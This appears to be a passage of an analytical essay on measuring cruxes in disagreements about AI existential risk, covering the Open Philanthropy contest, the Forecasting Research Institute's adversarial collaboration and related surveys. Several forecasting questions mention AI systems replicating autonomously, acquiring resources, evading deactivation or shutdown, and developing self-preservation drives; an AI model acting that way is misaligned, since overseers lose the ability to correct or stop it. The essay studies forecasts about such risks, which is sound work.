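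The first of Zoellner's three conclusions was that nobody can justify an extremely high or extremely low P(doom). This doesn't follow from having many uncertain questions. Suppose there are ten independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is about 11%, so the risk is 11% if catastrophe requires all ten and 89% if safety does. If each condition has a 50% chance, which is as uncertain as anyone can be, the two results are 0.1% and 99.9%.

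The result depends on how the questions combine. Joseph Carlsmith has modelled catastrophe as requiring six conditions, while Nate Soares has argued that many things must go right for people to survive. In the earlier example with 20 questions, where the answers add up on the log-odds scale, someone undecided about all of them would be at about 41%, as Zoellner would expect. The result also depends on whether the conditions are independent. The chance that all ten conditions are true is 11% if they are independent, but 80% if they are either all true or all false together.

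Zoellner's argument is stronger if each answer would change P(doom) a lot. Someone who puts P(doom) at 99% but would drop to 40% on learning that some claim C is true can give C a probability of at most 1.7%, because any higher probability would bring their average below 99%. If C is an open question, 99% is too high. But his examples don't show that any of his five questions has such a large effect. When both answers can be made to sound like good news, it isn't clear which way the estimate should move, or by how much.

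Zoellner's second conclusion was that the list weakens the precautionary principle "a bit". This principle advises people to avoid actions that might cause a disaster, even when the evidence is incomplete. He argued that nobody can tell whether research into AI consciousness, for example, raises or lowers the risk, so nobody can say which choice is cautious. That may be right about consciousness research, but it is less convincing as a general rule, because someone can be unsure whether AI centralises power and still have good reason to think that testing a system before release is safer than not testing it.

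Third, Zoellner wanted people to give extra weight to those with hands-on experience of AI, since alignment depends on details of the technology. He expected this to be his most controversial point on LessWrong. The extra weight is reasonable for questions such as how well a training method works. But practical experience with AI is little help in predicting how governments would respond to a warning shot, and no help with quantum mechanics. The proposal also fits poorly with his premise that the answers are practically impossible to know in advance, because that would apply to practitioners too.

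### The contest's outcome

Open Philanthropy announced the results of its contest at the end of September 2023. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023), Schukraft reported 135 submissions and named six winning essays, none by Mowshowitz. The judges didn't endorse everything in the winning essays, and in some cases they liked an essay because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected. Schukraft wrote that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners.

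Chris Leong asked how far the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, since the winners seemed to suggest it was now less worried. Schukraft replied that the entries hadn't collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". The contest invited challenges to those views, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical about the risk than the judges were. Another reader, ShayBenMoshe, then asked whether any submission had changed a judge's mind in one of the ways described in the contest rules, which included identifying a crux. Nobody seems to have answered.

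Critics of one first-prize essay, for example, rejected its argument at different points. In it, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that interest rates showed no sign that investors expected transformative AI within 30 years. If markets are good at using available information, this is evidence that such AI is further away. Mowshowitz and others replied that investors weren't taking the possibility into account. Matthew Barnett's objection applied even if markets are efficient. He questioned whether expecting transformative AI would raise interest rates, because optimism about investing could increase the supply of money to lend and push rates down.

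Another dispute concerned an essay by Alex Bates that had won a third prize. The essay treated catastrophe as a series of steps and combined forecasters' estimates for each one. Jaime Sevilla objected that this treated the estimates for different steps as independent. Suppose there are two steps, and Ana gives each a 90% chance while Ben gives each 10%. Their overall estimates are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging their estimates for each step first gives 50% and 50%, which multiply to only 25%, because averaging first ignores that the same person gave both high estimates. Sevilla recommended working out each forecaster's overall estimate before combining them.

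Mowshowitz congratulated the winners and asked how anyone could use the results. The announcement didn't identify which points the judges had found useful, which had "merely crystalized disagreements" and which they had rejected. He expected that almost nobody would know what to do with all the work entrants and judges had put in. He regretted not having entered his rebuttal of the interest-rate essay. He also set up six prediction markets, one for each winning essay, on whether he would later consider reviewing it a good use of his time.

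## Later attempts to list and measure cruxes, 2024 to 2026

Neither "The Crux List" nor the contest showed how much each disagreement mattered. In April 2024, Englander's *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!* counted a proposition as a crux only if a person gave it a 5% to 95% chance of being true and their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe would shift by at least 5% depending on the answer. Englander also accepted variables, such as the year AGI arrives, and groups of propositions that matter only in combination.

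If the 5% shift means five percentage points, some people can't have a crux. Suppose someone gives C a 5% chance and puts the risk at 5% if C is true and zero otherwise. C barely qualifies, and their overall risk estimate is 0.05 × 5% = 0.25%. Anyone with a lower estimate has no crux by this definition, however willing they are to change their mind.

The replies were more technical than most of Mowshowitz's questions. One reader asked whether AI will become more capable mainly through better model designs or through training on data that earlier models helped to produce. If the gains come mainly from data, people could inspect it at each step and correct a system that was starting to misunderstand human values. A better design might bring new abilities all at once, leaving no chance to make such corrections along the way.

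Another reader listed six claims and gave a confidence for each. For example, they were 90% sure that developers will mostly keep failing to train general reasoning from scratch with rare rewards, and said their P(doom) "would jump a lot" if this was wrong. The replies contain hardly any numbers for how much a crux would change P(doom), so it is still hard to tell which cruxes have the largest effect. One commenter linked their own taxonomy of counterarguments to AI risk, "inspired by" Mowshowitz's post.

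### An experiment with sceptics and worriers

A more careful attempt to measure cruxes was already under way when Mowshowitz wrote his list. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran it from 1 April to 31 May 2023 with funding from Open Philanthropy. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in March 2024, describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

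The participants were 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, and all 11 had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The concerned group included AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Participants argued on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

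The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or annual world output below $1 trillion. The definition is narrow enough to exclude a permanent dictatorship, for instance, so it removes many of the disputes at the start of Mowshowitz's list.

Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six gave the policy response to AI as their reason.

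Little of the remaining disagreement came from misunderstanding. At the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments, and the summaries mostly matched what the other side had written. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, a shorter account of the study, noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, which was that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own first argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Carlsmith and Soares also disagree about which outcome requires many things to happen.

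### How the researchers scored a crux

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes and about an hour on each of four questions. Nearly all the questions concerned events by 2030. Each participant gave a probability for the event and a probability of catastrophe if it happened, and the researchers worked out the probability of catastrophe if it didn't.

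From these numbers they calculated a "value of information", the amount a person expects to learn about the catastrophe from the answer. Let p be the person's current estimate and q the estimate they would have after learning the answer. The size of that update is:

q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

The value of information is the average of the updates for "yes" and "no", weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues usually reported it as a percentage of the maximum, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

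In one of Rosenberg and colleagues' examples, Alice puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her risk estimate would be 28% if this happens and 15.7% if it doesn't. The 12-point gap easily passes Englander's test, but the question gets only about 2% of the maximum score.

A question can explain much of a disagreement and still score low. In the first example with Ana and Ben, C accounted for their entire 24-point gap, but this formula gives it a score of only about 3% for Ana and 7% for Ben, because both would still be very unsure whether the catastrophe will happen after learning the answer.

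The researchers therefore used a separate measure, "value of discrimination", for how much closer two people expect their views to be after learning the answer to a question. They calculated it for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The best question, which was the strongest crux for 49 pairs, was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate autonomously, acquire resources and evade deactivation.

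For the median pair, the sceptic started at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. A "yes" would move them to 0.22% and 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. A "no" would leave the sceptic's forecast almost unchanged and lower the concerned participant's to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. The researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance of "yes", which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points. The best crux is therefore expected to close about one point of the gap, or 5.35% of the disagreement on the study's logarithmic scale. All of that reduction comes from the concerned participant lowering their forecast if METR finds nothing.

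The table gives the median forecasts for this question and four others. The figures in a row may come from different people, so they don't combine exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned / sceptics) | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous capabilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32.4% / 0.1% |
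| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| AI, unprompted, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI software | 10% / 2% | 30% / 0.21% | 20.7% / 0.1% |
| The US government requires tests of AI systems before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.1% | 21% / 0.1% |

Of the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic wouldn't change their view at all if the alignment researchers became less worried, so that question would probably push the groups further apart. Rosenberg and colleagues thought participants were treating a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that convincing evidence had appeared. That is reasonable, but an opponent can't tell from such a crux what to argue.

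### Many small disagreements or a few deep ones

These results seem to support Mowshowitz's thesis. For the median pair, the answer to any one question in the study would close at most about 6% of the gap, and perhaps twenty such answers would close all of it. But the researchers didn't ask how people would react to several answers at once. If METR finds dangerous capabilities, AI is probably also good at writing AI, so learning both answers might close little more of the gap than learning one.

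The scores would probably have been low in any case. The Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that if one question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. This is true when both sides think the event about equally likely. If two people give C the same probability, the gap they should expect after learning whether C happened equals their current gap. Ana and Ben could expect to converge only because they disagreed about how likely C was. Sceptics also can't think a large proportional increase in their estimate is likely, since someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 1%.

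The longer-term forecasts suggest a simpler disagreement. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, including the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

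| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the broader set of outcomes, its estimate was about five times theirs by 2100, and only a third higher over the whole thousand years. Much of the dispute is therefore about which outcomes count and how soon they might come. In percentage points, though, the gap for 2100 is larger under the broader definition, at 27 rather than 20.

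The two groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. A person's starting point could push their answers to many questions in the same direction.

One commenter asked whether the concerned group trusts long arguments in general or only those about AI, which the study couldn't show. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record is evidence against a break.

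The number of cruxes may also depend on who is counting. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (2025), a joint project with Rajashree Agrawal, Molly argued that people build their views from different basic concepts. One person might treat two questions about government as nearly the same because they see both as tests of institutional competence, while another considers each crisis separately. Mowshowitz's several hundred questions could be hundreds of disputes for one reader and half a dozen for another.

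Overall, the study's results are more consistent with a few deep disagreements that surface in many places than with hundreds of independent ones. But it had only 22 participants, and the researchers chose them because they disagreed.

### What a conditional forecast includes

All these scores depend on conditional forecasts, which are easy to misread. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI starts doing serious, visible harm, and a legislature passes a safety law 80% of the time if that happens and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Without the law, the risk of catastrophe is 40% if AI is doing harm and 5% if it isn't, and the law cuts either risk by a quarter. The risk is then about 21% given that the law passes and about 7% given that it doesn't. The law's passage is evidence of higher risk even though the law reduces risk, because the legislature mostly passes it when AI is already doing harm.

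Most participants seem to have forecast this way, counting everything the event would reveal about the world. The results can help show which evidence would change people's minds, but they don't show which policies would reduce the risk.

People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same condition. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year before 2070, ten participants thought the risk of catastrophe would be higher, eight thought it would be lower, and four saw no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people can control powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

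Forecasts about warning shots were especially unstable. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to suppose that AIs had caused mass deaths twice before 2030, with more victims the second time. Given this, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the one-hour version. The one-hour figure was below the group's starting estimate, and individual answers in that version ranged from 6% to 90%. Mowshowitz's questions about how people would respond to warning shots are therefore harder to use as cruxes than they seem, because people who agree that one has happened may disagree about whether to worry more.

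### Finding more informative questions

Some questions are still much more informative than others. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100 and then named plausible events that would change it substantially. The researchers arranged these events in a tree, in which a later event can be conditional on an earlier one, and wrote 75 forecasting questions from them.

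Eight superforecasters then scored 13 of these questions and ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

The best question, at 6.34% of the maximum score, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. The second best, at 3.55%, was whether AI systems would take away important freedoms by 2030, for example by stopping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%. Mowshowitz gave a lot of space to visible harm and the response to it, so that part of his list may be more useful than its position near the end suggests. However, the scores mostly describe what would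 change sceptics' views, and the experts cared more about whether alignment had succeeded.

Interviews like these take a lot of work, but AI might do some of it. At a small tournament in 2023, Molly and Agrawal had people judge cruxes without knowing whether a person or a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 had written them. Based on the judges' forecasts, the model's cruxes were on average more informative than the human-written ones.

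### Why experts disagree

A survey of a larger group also suggests that beliefs about AI risk come in clusters. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with experience in AI, about a tenth of those he had invited, to rate nine statements. Those who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could simply turn the AIs off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. A second cluster combined concern about catastrophe with the belief that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

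The clusters are loose, since Field's diagram of them includes correlations as low as 0.25, at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in another. Whether respondents agreed that some AIs may deserve moral concern, as 57% did, had little to do with their other answers. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper about debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, separates moral premises from definitional, factual and causal ones, and Field's result suggests that this separation is worth making.

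Field thought that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. Of those surveyed, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. People who knew the idea better were somewhat less likely to think that others overstate the risks (correlation −0.23). But people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship.

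Field also tested whether reading a short passage would change participants' minds. Each participant read one chosen at random, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. The warnings had no clear effect. Less than five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the institute's sceptics also barely changed their views after spending a median of 80 hours on the subject.

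Breaking P(doom) into parts helps locate disagreements only if people estimate the parts themselves. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) contains a model with four components and values for them that fit the published estimates of well-known experts, from 0% for Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Yudkowsky. Different values can produce the same total, so a good fit doesn't reveal which component LeCun and Yudkowsky disagree about.

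A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for a risk and how strong it is against. Someone with good evidence on both sides and someone with almost none might both answer 50%, and new evidence should usually move the second person more.

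### Whether events changed anyone's mind

Most of the institute's questions stay open until 2030, but events have already provided evidence on some of the disputes in Mowshowitz's list, such as whether governments and the public would respond to danger from AI. During the study, regulators began to react to GPT-4, and many leading figures in AI signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because the change in public attitudes made a slowdown more likely. Another lowered theirs from 25% to 20% because important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected.

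The answer to this question therefore did change people's views, but they hadn't predicted it would. Rosenberg and colleagues noted that concerned participants often expected policy changes to make little difference to their estimates. As the table of cruxes shows, the median member of each group expected that a law requiring tests would not change their estimate. If people are poor judges of what would change their minds, the scores may miss important cruxes, and so may any list people compile by asking themselves the same question.

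Surprising progress in mathematics should have had little effect on estimates of AI risk. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, earlier than either group expected. In the 2023 study, participants considered how the risk would change if AI solved novel mathematical problems, which AI systems now do. The median sceptic said the risk would then be 0.12% instead of 0.10%. The median concerned participant said 20% instead of about 24%, so if anything this progress would have made them slightly less worried.
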